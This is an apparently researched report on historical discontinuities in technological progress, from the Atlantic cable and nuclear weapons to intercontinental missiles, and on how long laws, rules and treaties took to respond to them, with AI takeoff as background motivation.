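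In the United States, Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish results on graphite, a material for controlling neutrons in a reactor, and stopped another physicist from publishing the idea of a plutonium bomb. The government later blocked such papers systematically. But Soviet scientists inferred that the Americans were building a bomb when the names of leading physicists disappeared from the journals. Published evidence could also go unnoticed. German scientists had wrongly rejected graphite because of a faulty measurement, and Ord finds no sign that they noticed a correct Soviet measurement published in 1940.

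Insiders could forecast the atomic bomb's power much better than its cost. In July 1941 a British government committee predicted that 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 3,600 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb used five or six times as much uranium and produced about 13,000 tons, so the prediction per kilogram was close. The committee estimated that a plant would cost $20 million, but the American plants for the uranium bomb cost more than forty times that.

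### Money, ambition and odd demand

Ord distinguishes between progress that needs insight from a few talented people and progress that governments can buy with money and ordinary labour. Isolating enough uranium-235 for a bomb was mostly the second kind. The US government spent about $15 million on the bomb between October 1939 and September 1942, then about $1.8 billion in the next three years. At its peak, the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people. About two-thirds of the spending went on building plants. A smaller budget would have delayed the bomb, but the first one would probably still have been thousands of times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, because its energy came from nuclear fission.

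The date of the Atlantic telegraph depended on the persistence of Cyrus Field, an American businessman who led all five attempts to lay a cable, put in large sums and repeatedly formed new companies. The 1858 cable failed after about a month, and the next working one took eight years, mostly because the project lacked support. Grace thinks Field may have brought fast transatlantic messages forward by years without much changing the size of the jump.

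Ambition determined both the size and the date of the *Great Eastern*'s jump. As far as Grace can tell, the ship existed because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it was a good idea. He designed it to take passengers to the Far East, but the demand never appeared. The ship apparently never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years before new owners used it to lay the 1866 cable.

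The Pyramid of Djoser may have had a similar cause. The record height for a structure had taken seven thousand years to rise from 5 to 13 metres. Djoser's pyramid reached 62.5 metres, and four more pyramids in turn raised the record to 146.5 metres within about a century. A likely explanation is that a ruler wanted a huge monument and had the means to build it, but the evidence is too thin to rule out a large advance in building methods.

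The George Washington Bridge combined a new idea with strong demand. It connects New York City with New Jersey and was the world's busiest road bridge as of 2016, so a long span there was very valuable. Its designers used a new theory that let them make the bridge unusually thin and leave out the customary trusses. Grace is still unsure why its span was so far beyond the trend.

The Paris Gun came from a very odd demand. In late 1916 a technical manager at Krupp, the German arms maker, proposed a gun with a range of 100 kilometres to General Ludendorff, who approved it on condition that it was ready for production within 14 months. A shell had to leave the barrel at an unprecedented 1,500 metres per second to travel that far (Porter 2021, *Back to the Drawing Board*). The finished gun threw shells about 25 miles into the air, but altitude was only a by-product of range. The gun was meant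 to frighten Parisians. It carried a small payload, wore out its barrels quickly and could hit nothing smaller than a city. Engineers may have been able to build something like it for years but had no reason to. If so, the altitude record had been a poor guide to what was technically possible.

### Narrow features and competition

The Paris Gun also illustrates why single features jump more often than overall performance. A designer can improve one feature enormously by sacrificing others, as Krupp sacrificed accuracy and Brunel sacrificed profit, but those losses reduce overall performance. Even when nothing is sacrificed, one feature is only part of overall performance. If overall performance is measured as the geometric mean of ten features (the tenth root of their product), a tenfold gain in one feature raises it by only 26%.

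Nuclear weapons jumped in explosive power per kilogram, but not at first in destruction per dollar. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that by 1950, when the United States had more than a hundred bombs, they cost about a tenth as much as conventional firebombing for the same destruction. That change was still very fast, but it took five years, and someone tracking costs could have seen part of it happening.

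A broad measure can also jump when the narrower trends it covers are smooth. Rockets improved gradually, but the speed record for crossing the Atlantic by any means jumped when they overtook aircraft. Measuring only the best of several competing technologies can produce an abrupt change in the trend, while averaging over features smooths progress.

Competition is another reason to expect smooth progress. When many people are trying to improve the same thing, they find the easy improvements quickly, and each remaining one tends to be small and difficult. If someone finds a way to make a large improvement, a rival has probably already made part of it. If this is right, jumps should occur mostly in measures that few people are trying to improve, such as how high a gun can fire a shell. Grace lists this as a question still to be tested.

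Ocean liners support the argument but also show its limits. Shipowners competed for the Blue Riband, the title held by the fastest regular liner across the Atlantic, and passenger ships got gradually faster for about eighty years. In AI Impacts' data from 1841 until the first nonstop transatlantic flight in 1919, only the *Oregon* of 1884 was at least ten years ahead of the trend. The 1919 flight was so much faster that liners would have needed several centuries to match it at their past rate of improvement. Competition had used up the easy improvements in ships, but it had no effect on what a different technology could do.

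People also don't start trying to improve many important measures until shortly before those measures matter. Before 1939 nobody was trying to get more explosive power out of a kilogram of uranium, so there was no series of small improvements to watch. Even where people are already competing to improve a measure, effort can rise abruptly. US spending on the atomic bomb grew more than a hundredfold from one three-year period to the next, so someone who assumed steady funding would have expected the bomb much later than it arrived.

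But spending can grow a hundredfold only from a low base. The Manhattan Project's spending peaked at about 0.4% of US economic output. A field that already takes 1% of a country's output could not grow a hundredfold, because it would then take all of that output. Sudden spending is therefore most likely to cause a jump in a field that still looks small and unimportant.

### Sorting the ten jumps

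| Event | Main cause | Earliest useful signal | Who could have foreseen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Atlantic cable, 1858 | Distance threshold | Telegraphs working on land | The public |
| Second Atlantic cable, 1866 | Distance threshold, Field's persistence | The first cable's month of service | The public |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Distance threshold | Aircraft speed and range | The public |
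| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Distance threshold | Rocket performance from 1944 | The public |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Probably a ruler's ambition | Building plans | Probably insiders |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Brunel's ambition | Brunel's plans | Insiders, then anyone who saw it being built |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | New design theory, strong demand | Engineers' plans | Insiders, then anyone who saw it being built |
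| Paris Gun, 1918 | Odd demand | Krupp's proposal in 1916 | Insiders |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | New physical effect, concentrated spending | Papers of 1939, then secret calculations | Insiders, after early public warnings |
| Yttrium barium copper oxide, 1987 | New physical effect | A related ceramic in 1986 | Almost nobody |

Public trends were enough to foresee four of the ten jumps, insiders had good notice of another five, and one surprised nearly everyone. This sorting is a judgement, and hindsight makes the jumps look more foreseeable than they were. The aircraft and rocket trends are easy to pick out now that they have led somewhere, but an observer in 1910 would also have been following inventions that came to nothing. Nuclear weapons would count as a surprise to nearly everyone if foresight were judged from before December 1938, by which time even Szilard had given up on the idea.

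The public signals were also a better guide to the size of a jump than to its date. In 1858 anyone could see that a working cable would carry short messages far faster than a ship, but not that the next one would take eight years. Knowing the likely size, an institution could have prepared a response without knowing when it would need it.

For the five jumps in the insiders' group, advance warning depended on access to the people doing the work. Nobody could hide Brunel's ship or the New York bridge once construction began. The Paris Gun and the atomic bomb were military secrets, and a foreign government could learn of them only through spies or by noticing, as Soviet scientists did, who had stopped publishing.

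## How long laws, rules and treaties take

Early notice of a capability jump is useful only if an institution can act before the jump arrives. To respond, officials have to recognise the problem, get it onto the agenda of a body with the power to act, draft a measure, adopt it and bring it into force. Most published figures cover only drafting and adoption, because official records usually begin when someone announces work on a measure. These figures therefore understate the response lag, which starts when the capability is first demonstrated.

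### US agency rules

In the United States, agencies write most technical rules under powers that Congress has given them. An agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and then publishes a final rule. A 2009 study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 16 rules took just over four years on average. Rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees financial markets, averaged just over one year, while those from the Food and Drug Administration averaged seven years. The quickest rule took eight months and the slowest almost fourteen years. Complexity and economic importance did not explain most of the variation.

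These figures depend on the agencies' own estimates of when each rulemaking began. Officials told GAO that staff had sometimes worked on an issue for years before the rulemaking formally started. For most of the rules, preparing the proposal took at least as long as everything after it.

Rules on workplace safety have taken even longer. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) examines 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. They took 93 months on average, including about 54 before OSHA published a proposal. GAO counted from the date OSHA publicly announced work on a standard, or first put it on its agenda if there was no announcement, to the date it published the final rule.

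OSHA is slow partly because courts require it to show, industry by industry, that employers can meet a standard and afford to do so. Its staff gather much of the evidence by visiting workplaces, generally with the employer's permission. Designing an industry survey and getting it approved takes at least a year.

Deadlines seem to speed up standards. Congress or a court set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and these averaged 55 months, so the other 49 must have averaged about 100 months. The deadlines may not explain the whole difference, since Congress also exempted at least three of the nine from some of the usual steps.

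Broader samples give shorter averages than OSHA's. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) describes a study by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found that economically significant rules, generally those that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, took about 2.5 years on average from their first listing on the government's regulatory agenda. The average had been rising, and Public Citizen's *Unsafe Delays* (2016) puts it at 3.4 years for rules completed in 2015. White House review accounts for little of this time. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*, it typically takes about two and a half months.

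There is less evidence about how long agencies take to start. GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration began most of its rulemakings within two years of a mandate from Congress or a safety recommendation. If an agency took two years to begin and four to finish, the rule would arrive six years after the mandate or recommendation. This is a rough estimate because it combines figures from different agencies, and it leaves out the time needed to notice the problem. A final rule can then usually take effect 30 days after publication, or 60 if it is a major one.

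### Emergency rules and European laws

US agencies can skip proposing a rule first when they have "good cause", such as a natural disaster or an epidemic. They may then issue an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately, and ask for comments afterwards. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) finds that agencies issued between two and ten major rules a year without a prior proposal in normal times, but 55 in response to COVID-19. GAO did not measure how soon these rules followed the events that prompted them.

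An agency may have emergency powers but find them hard to use. OSHA can issue emergency temporary standards, but GAO reported in 2012 that OSHA had not done so since 1983 because it found the required evidence too difficult to compile.

The European Union (EU) can also legislate quickly. The European Commission proposes most EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, then have to agree on them. The European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure* covers 415 laws completed between 2019 and 2024, which took 20 months on average from proposal to signature. Laws that didn't go through the Parliament's urgent procedure averaged 24 months, and those that did averaged 1.7 months. For example, the Commission proposed a law to speed up ammunition production for Ukraine on 3 May 2023, and it was ready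 for signature on 20 July.

Most of the urgent laws concerned Brexit, COVID-19 or the war in Ukraine. They were narrow, often temporary, and had cross-party support. Without such agreement, a law can take far longer. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) gives an average of 39 months for laws that needed a second reading, and the Council blocked a law on women's representation on company boards for ten years.

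The EU figures start at the Commission's proposal, so they leave out most of the preparation, when officials may have to assess the law's likely effects and consult the people it would affect. EPICENTER's *Speed Over Substance* (2026) discusses a package of reforms, presented in April 2026, that the Commission hopes will speed up lawmaking. A law may also need further work after it is signed. An EU directive, for instance, takes effect through national laws, and the think tank Bruegel finds that member states are slow to write EU law into their statutes and to comply with it.

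| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Average time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent EU laws | Commission's proposal | Signature | 1.7 months | European Parliament |
| Other EU laws | Commission's proposal | Signature | 24 months | European Parliament |
| Economically significant US rules | First listing on the regulatory agenda | Rule issued | About 2.5 years | Legal Planet |
| 16 US rules from four agencies | Agency's estimate of when work began | Final rule published | Just over 4 years | GAO |
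| OSHA standards with a deadline | Public announcement or agenda listing | Final rule published | 4 years 7 months | GAO |
| Other OSHA standards | Public announcement or agenda listing | Final rule published | About 8 years 4 months | Calculated from GAO |

### Treaties

Treaties often take longer still, because a certain number of governments usually have to ratify a treaty before it binds anyone. Governments negotiated the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea from 1973 to 1982, and it came into force in 1994. In February 2009 they decided to negotiate a treaty on mercury pollution. They adopted it in October 2013, and it came into force in August 2017.

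Governments can move faster if they go ahead without the countries that object. In October 1996 Canada invited other countries to agree on a ban on anti-personnel mines within about a year. They signed a treaty in December 1997, and it came into force in March 1999. The United States, Russia and China did not join, so the treaty did not bind some of the most important military powers.

A treaty followed unusually quickly after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in the Soviet Union on 26 April 1986. By September governments had agreed on a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. It came into force on 27 October, six months after the explosion. Its requirements were light, since countries that joined had to share information but not close or rebuild any reactors.

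These four treaties are examples and cannot give a reliable average. They suggest that a demanding treaty with wide membership can take a decade or two, and that governments can finish sooner if they accept fewer members or weaker obligations.

### Self-driving cars and hacking

There is much less data on how long lawmakers take to respond to a new technology than on how long they take to complete a measure. *Regulatory lags for New Technology*, a set of notes from June 2013, gives three examples, with lags of more than five years for high-frequency trading, more than six for self-driving cars and about 30 for computer hacking.

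Nevada passed the first law on self-driving cars in 2011, six years after several vehicles completed a 2005 desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The race clearly demonstrated the technology, but the cars were not yet sharing public roads with ordinary drivers. Google announced in autumn 2010 that its cars had driven more than 100,000 miles, and a lobbyist approached Nevada's lawmakers in January 2011. Measured from Google's announcement, the lag was less than a year.

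Nevada's law also differed from the usual idea of a technology outrunning regulation in that Google wanted the law. Most states neither allowed nor banned self-driving cars, and the company needed a clear legal position. In the notes, "regulatory delay" means that a technology is held up because it needs permission, and "regulatory lag" means that a technology is already in use and regulators have yet to react. Nevada's law had elements of both. It required the state's motor vehicle department to write rules for testing the cars, but left largely unsettled who would pay for accidents.

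The figure for hacking is harder to justify because the notes don't show which event marks the end of the lag. They start in the mid-1960s, when people discovered how to trick the telephone network into giving them free calls. Counting until the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a second US computer law, both from the mid-1980s, gives a lag of about 20 years. Counting until Operation Sundevil, a US crackdown on hackers in 1990, gives about 25. The notes also mention Julian Assange, whom Australian police raided in 1991 and who received only a fine in 1995. Counting until the fine gives 30 years.

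Manipulating a telephone exchange in 1965 was quite different from breaking into a bank's computers in 1985. The lag is much shorter than 20 years if it is measured from when many computers were connected to networks and criminals could do serious damage.

According to the notes, political systems usually take years to respond, so AI could go through a takeoff lasting half a decade or more without meaningful political control. Three examples are too few to support such a broad conclusion, but the rulemaking figures also suggest that several years is normal. But the notes' material on high-frequency trading includes one response that took only weeks.

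### High-frequency trading and the flash crash

High-frequency traders use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second. This reportedly became possible in 1998, remained marginal until 2005 and then grew sharply. By the time the SEC asked the public for information about it in January 2010, it already made up a large share of trading in American stocks.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an investment company used an automated program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. High-frequency traders bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. As prices fell, other traders withdrew, leaving few buyers. Share prices collapsed within minutes, then recovered most of the loss in about half an hour. Some shares briefly sold for one cent and others for $100,000.

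Stock exchanges already had circuit breakers, which are rules that halt trading when prices fall too far. These took effect only if the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by at least 10%. The Dow was down 9.16% at its lowest point that day, so trading continued even as individual shares lost almost all their value.

On 10 June, exactly five weeks after the crash, the SEC published new rules. If a share's price moved by 10% or more within five minutes, exchanges had to stop trading it for five minutes. The SEC acted this quickly by fast-tracking rule changes that the exchanges had proposed. It also made the rules a pilot that would run until December, which gave it time to adjust them.

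The new circuit breakers addressed sudden price swings but did not restrict high-frequency trading. They covered only shares in major indexes and some related products. A lawyer pointed out that trading in a share could stop while trading in its derivatives, whose value depends on that share, continued. In August 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. About two months later, the SEC was still only preparing to discuss such failures, at its eighth public forum on market structure in two years.

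Europe took longer to act but went further. In 2014, the EU adopted a law requiring firms to test and control their trading algorithms. It began to apply in January 2018, about thirteen years after high-frequency trading took off and nearly eight after the flash crash. Financial companies had lobbied hard during the negotiations. According to a press report, exchanges and their hired lobbyists met British members of the European Parliament at least 49 times about the legislation.

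### Recombinant DNA and ozone

Sometimes scientists recognise a danger before anything goes wrong. In 1973 the biologists Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues joined pieces of DNA from different sources and copied them inside bacteria. The technique, known as recombinant DNA, raised hopes of new medicines, but other scientists worried it might also create dangerous microbes.

In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers around the world to postpone the riskiest experiments with recombinant DNA. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned this approach into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

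The formal response therefore took about three years, and a voluntary pause on the riskiest work was in effect for part of that time. But the guidelines bound only work that received NIH money. Private companies could choose whether to follow them, and Congress debated several bills without passing any. If a complete response requires a law that binds everyone, the United States never completed its response. The feared accidents did not occur, and NIH began to relax the guidelines within a few years.

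The response to ozone depletion took much longer. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. These gases were then common in spray cans and refrigerators. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but CFCs remained in use for refrigeration, foam and cleaning electronics.

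In March 1985 governments signed a convention in which they agreed to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer, but it did not require any cuts in CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that a large share of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, which came into force in January 1989, more than fourteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper.

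The ozone hole probably made the Montreal Protocol easier to agree on, but it is hard to say by how much. Governments had already planned further talks on CFCs before they heard about the hole, and when they signed the protocol, scientists had not yet firmly established that CFCs had caused it. The protocol initially required a cut in CFCs of only about half. In 1990, governments agreed to phase them out completely.

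### What shortens a response

The flash crash led to a quick response partly because everyone could see it, but visible disasters don't always have this effect. Testimony to the US Senate HELP Committee describes a series of combustible dust explosions in American factories. After several fatal ones, including a 2003 explosion that killed six workers in North Carolina, a federal safety board recommended that OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, write a rule. Two years later, exploding sugar dust killed 14 workers at a refinery in Georgia, and three years after that, iron dust killed five more at another plant. Nearly six years after the recommendation, OSHA still had no rule.

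The number of organisations involved probably explains much of the difference between the SEC and OSHA. The SEC had to coordinate a small group of stock exchanges, which already had circuit breakers and were willing to change them. Many kinds of factories produce combustible dust, and OSHA would have had to show that its rule was feasible in each affected industry. Legal authority does not explain the difference, because both agencies already had the power to act.

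It was also unusually easy for NIH to act, because it could attach conditions to its grants without asking Congress for a new law. Researchers who wanted the money had to comply. This worked well while most of the relevant research was in universities that depended on public funding, but it would have worked much less well if private companies had been doing most of the research.

The availability of substitutes affected how quickly governments acted on ozone. Spray cans could use other gases or simple pumps, so the United States banned most CFC sprays four years after the first warning. Refrigerators needed new chemicals, which would take longer to develop. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Relatively few companies made CFCs, so governments could control the gases at the factory instead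 of inspecting every refrigerator.

Companies can speed up or slow down the response to a new technology, depending on whether they want new rules. Google helped bring about Nevada's law because it wanted permission to test its cars, whereas financial companies lobbied against European restrictions on their trading. Institutions may therefore take longer to respond to a technology whose developers want to avoid new rules than the history of self-driving cars suggests.

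### Problems with measuring lags

The choice of dates can change a lag from weeks to years, as the following examples show.

| Technology | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | DARPA race, 2005 | Nevada's law, 2011 | About 6 years |
| Self-driving cars | Google's announcement, 2010 | Nevada's law, 2011 | Less than 1 year |
| High-frequency trading | First possible, 1998 | US circuit breakers, 2010 | About 12 years |
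| High-frequency trading | Rapid growth, 2005 | US circuit breakers, 2010 | About 5 years |
| High-frequency trading | Flash crash, May 2010 | US circuit breakers, June 2010 | 5 weeks |
| Recombinant DNA | First experiments, 1973 | NIH guidelines, 1976 | About 3 years |
| CFCs | Ozone theory, 1974 | US ban on most sprays, 1978 | About 4 years |
| CFCs | Ozone theory, 1974 | Montreal Protocol in force, 1989 | More than 14 years |
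| CFCs | Ozone hole reported, 1985 | Montreal Protocol in force, 1989 | Less than 4 years |

The five-week figure for the flash crash is a good guide to how fast a prepared regulator can act after an accident. But high-frequency trading had been possible for twelve years when the crash happened, so the figure understates how long a society takes to control a new technology. The longer figures are more relevant to irreversible harm.

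Some technologies have no natural starting date because no single invention or demonstration creates the need for a new law. Bennett Moses notes that small improvements, such as slightly faster or cheaper manufacturing, rarely need a direct legal response, but together they may change society enough that the law changes too.

Averages also leave out responses that were unfinished or never happened. GAO's average of 93 months includes only the standards that OSHA finished, so it excludes the silica dust standard, which OSHA had been working on since 1997, fifteen years at the time. A list of technologies and the laws that eventually governed them likewise omits technologies that nobody regulated. Some of those needed no regulation, but others may have had the longest lags.

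A law may also take effect without solving the problem, or may not last. The fastest of the 58 OSHA standards, which updated the limits on workers' exposure to many hazardous substances, took only 15 months, but a court later struck it down. It still counts in the statistics as a quick success, although most of the new limits never gave workers lasting protection.

Some delay is useful because public comments can reveal mistakes in a proposal and testing can show whether a rule is practical. The scientists at Asilomar knew little about the risks of recombinant DNA, and a strict law passed in 1975 might have been hard to undo once the experiments turned out to be safer than many had feared. A long lag is therefore a sign of failure only if serious harm occurred, or became unavoidable, during the delay.

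The length of a lag depends heavily on which events mark its start and end, so a table of lags is of little use unless it names both events and gives a source for each. The 2013 notes give a lag of about 30 years for hacking, but their main dates imply 20. Readers can find this discrepancy only because the notes include the dates. Without them, other articles could repeat the 30-year figure and nobody could check it.

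## Whether institutions kept up with the largest jumps

Three of the ten large, robust jumps on AI Impacts' list came too fast for the institutions that might have controlled them to react, and all three were weapons. Another three needed some public response and got it before serious harm occurred, and the remaining four needed none. AI Impacts measured the jumps but did not assess the responses, so these judgments are this report's own.

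### Scoring the ten jumps

A jump needed a new response if it created a danger that existing rules and ordinary caution did not cover. Each lag in the table is the time from the first demonstration to a measure taking effect. A jump came too fast for institutions to react if serious harm, or a change that would be very hard to reverse, came before any rule that might have prevented it.

| Jump | New response needed? | First national measure counted | First international rule counted | Serious harm or lasting change came first? | Outran institutions? |
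|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | No | – | – | – | No |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | No | – | – | – | No |
| First Atlantic cable, 1858 | Yes, a minor one | 27 years | 30 years | No | No |
| Second Atlantic cable, 1866 | Yes, a minor one | 19 years | 22 years | No | No |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Yes | None | About 2 years | Yes | Yes, on a small scale |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Yes | 1 year (Britain), 7 years (US) | 3 years | No | No |
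| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | No | – | – | – | No |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Yes | 1 year | 18 years for a limit on tests, 25 for a limit on ownership | Yes | Yes |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Yes | 6 months, but only to catch up | 15 years | Yes | Yes |
| Yttrium barium copper oxide, 1987 | No | – | – | – | No |

Some jumps caused harm even though they required no new response from institutions. A boiler explosion on the *Great Eastern*'s maiden voyage killed six people, as Grace notes, but boiler explosions were already a familiar danger on steamships. The George Washington Bridge is a less clear case. In 1940 the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, an even more slender design based on the same theory, twisted apart in the wind. No person died, and engineers changed how they designed long bridges without waiting for a new law.

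The Paris Gun is the weakest example among the three overruns. It began shelling Paris in March 1918 and killed roughly 250 people before the Germans withdrew it that summer. The Treaty of Versailles later required Germany to hand over a complete gun, but according to Grace, Germany didn't comply. Ordinary artillery did far more damage in the same war, and the gun had little influence on later weapons.

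Three in ten is a very uncertain figure. Even if the jumps were independent and a fair sample, it would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The jumps are not all independent, since the two cables came from one project and missiles mattered mainly because they could carry nuclear warheads. They are not a fair sample either, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The list shows that large jumps sometimes arrive too fast for institutions to react, but it can't be used to estimate how likely that is for the next one.

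The details of each case are more useful than the count. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) make this point about the early nuclear years in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, which studies that period for lessons about technologies such as AI. They treat the period as a single observation that one large shock could have changed, so they focus on how people formed beliefs and made decisions. They also warn that states controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private companies do most of the work on AI.

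### Late rules for cables and aircraft

A ship could break a telegraph cable by dragging an anchor across it, and on the high seas it was unclear whose law applied. In March 1884, governments signed a convention to protect submarine cables. Britain passed an act to enforce it in 1885, and the convention came into force in May 1888, nearly 22 years after the second Atlantic cable began working. The convention made breaking a cable deliberately or through culpable negligence a punishable offence. A shipowner who sacrificed an anchor or net to avoid damaging a cable could claim compensation.

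This was a very long lag, but it did little harm because companies could repair their cables. In 1866 the crew of the *Great Eastern* recovered the cable they had lost in mid-ocean the year before and completed it. The convention also did not restrict countries at war. In August 1914 a British ship cut German cables in the English Channel within hours of Britain's declaration of war.

The jump in transatlantic speed had almost nothing to do with the Paris Convention, although governments signed it on 13 October 1919, only four months after Alcock and Brown landed in Ireland on 15 June. Negotiators had started work on it at the Paris peace conference before the flight, in response to wartime advances in aircraft. The convention confirmed that each country controls the airspace above its territory and set common rules for registering aircraft and licensing pilots. It came into force in July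 1922.

The United States signed the Paris Convention but never ratified it. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926, seven years after the Atlantic crossing and 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. By then, travelling stunt pilots had caused many accidents. Aviation industry leaders asked for federal safety rules because they thought the public would not trust air travel without them. Opponents distrusted federal interference or wanted to leave regulation to the states.

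American law therefore did fall behind aviation for a time, but because flying gradually spread, not because of the 1919 jump. Institutions had plenty of time to prepare after the crossing. Regular passenger flights across the Atlantic by aeroplane didn't begin until 1939, twenty years after Alcock and Brown showed that a non-stop crossing was possible.

### Nuclear weapons

The first nuclear explosion took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and an American bomber dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima 21 days later. Almost nobody outside the Manhattan Project knew about the test, so no public institution could have responded to it in time. Counting from the scientific papers of April 1939, institutions had a little over six years of warning. The first American law on atomic energy came more than seven years after those papers, and the first treaty to limit who could own nuclear weapons took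 effect nearly 31 years after.

Congress acted quickly once the bomb became public. The army helped draft a first bill, which reached Congress in October 1945. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress and eventually President Truman rejected it because it gave the military too much power. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that the Senate approved it on 1 June 1946 and the House on 20 July, and that Truman signed it on 1 August. A civilian commission took over the laboratories and factories on 1 January 1947.

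The act decided who would run the American nuclear programme, but it could not stop another country from building a bomb. That required an agreement with the Soviet Union, and some people had asked for one before the first test. Zaidi and Dafoe describe how the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin talks on international control. In September 1944 two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised that other countries could catch up within four years.

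In March 1946, soon after the war, a group of consultants that included Robert Oppenheimer proposed a detailed plan for an international authority that would own all the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear activity itself, because they thought inspections alone would not be enough. Under the plan, the United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

Bernard Baruch, a financier and Truman's choice to represent the United States, presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch had added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium, so the Soviet Union would have given up secret information while the United States still had all its bombs. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them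 within three months, and they would consider how to check compliance only after the ban was in place.

The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* says neither side showed any inclination to change its position during the next six months. The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Department of Energy dates the vote to 31 December 1946, but Kihss's *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (1946) places it at the meeting on 30 December. The abstentions mattered more than the ten votes because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council.

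The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, followed by Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. To Vima, a Greek newspaper, dates the UN General Assembly's first formal discussion of the spread of nuclear weapons to 1959. The first broad nuclear treaty, in 1963, banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but did not limit who could have the weapons. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Treaty on the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (Non-Proliferation Treaty or NPT)*, governments adopted the treaty on 12 June 1968 and it came into force on 5 March 1970. It allowed the five countries that had already tested a bomb to keep their weapons and committed the other members to doing without them.

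### Intercontinental missiles

The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile in August 1957 and used a rocket of the same type to launch the satellite Sputnik that October. Grace estimates that the shortest time to send a weapon between Moscow and New York fell from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes. Unlike a bomber, a missile could not be recalled after launch.

The United States first responded within six months, setting up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, later renamed DARPA, in February 1958. That October it opened NASA to run a civilian space programme. Both agencies were meant to help the country catch up, and neither limited missiles. By the early 1960s, American radar stations in the Arctic could give about 15 minutes' warning of an attack. In June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct communications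 link.

The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to limit the missiles themselves until May 1972, fifteen years after the Soviet test. By then the United States had 1,054 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet Union had about 1,600, including those under construction. The agreements, which came into force that October, froze these numbers for five years but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

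Nuclear-armed missiles are an overrun only if their build-up counts as a lasting change. The United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other's cities in under an hour years before any agreement limited the missiles, and more than half a century later the United States and Russia still can. No country has ever fired a nuclear-armed missile in war, so someone who counted only deaths would take missiles off the list of overruns.

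Institutions had about sixteen years to prepare for intercontinental missiles, which was a fairly long warning. German rockets had made the missiles foreseeable by 1944, and the first ones were ready for use around 1960. The first limits on them came in 1972.

### Chlorine gas and the first masks

Poison gas is not on AI Impacts' list, but during the First World War armies developed protection against it far faster than governments agreed on rules. As early as 1862, a New Yorker named John Doughty sent the US secretary of war a drawing of an artillery shell filled with chlorine, according to Joy's *Historical Aspects of Medical Defense Against Chemical Warfare*. In 1899, governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas.

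The 1899 Hague declaration banned projectiles whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. It came sixteen years before the first large gas attack, but its wording was too narrow. According to Heller's *Chemical Warfare in World War I*, the German military told its scientists to find a way round it. They first designed a gas shell that also contained explosive, so that spreading gas was not its only purpose. Then the chemist Fritz Haber suggested releasing chlorine from commercial gas cylinders, which were not projectiles. By 10 March 1915, German troops had put 5,730 cylinders in place, then waited more than a month for the right wind.

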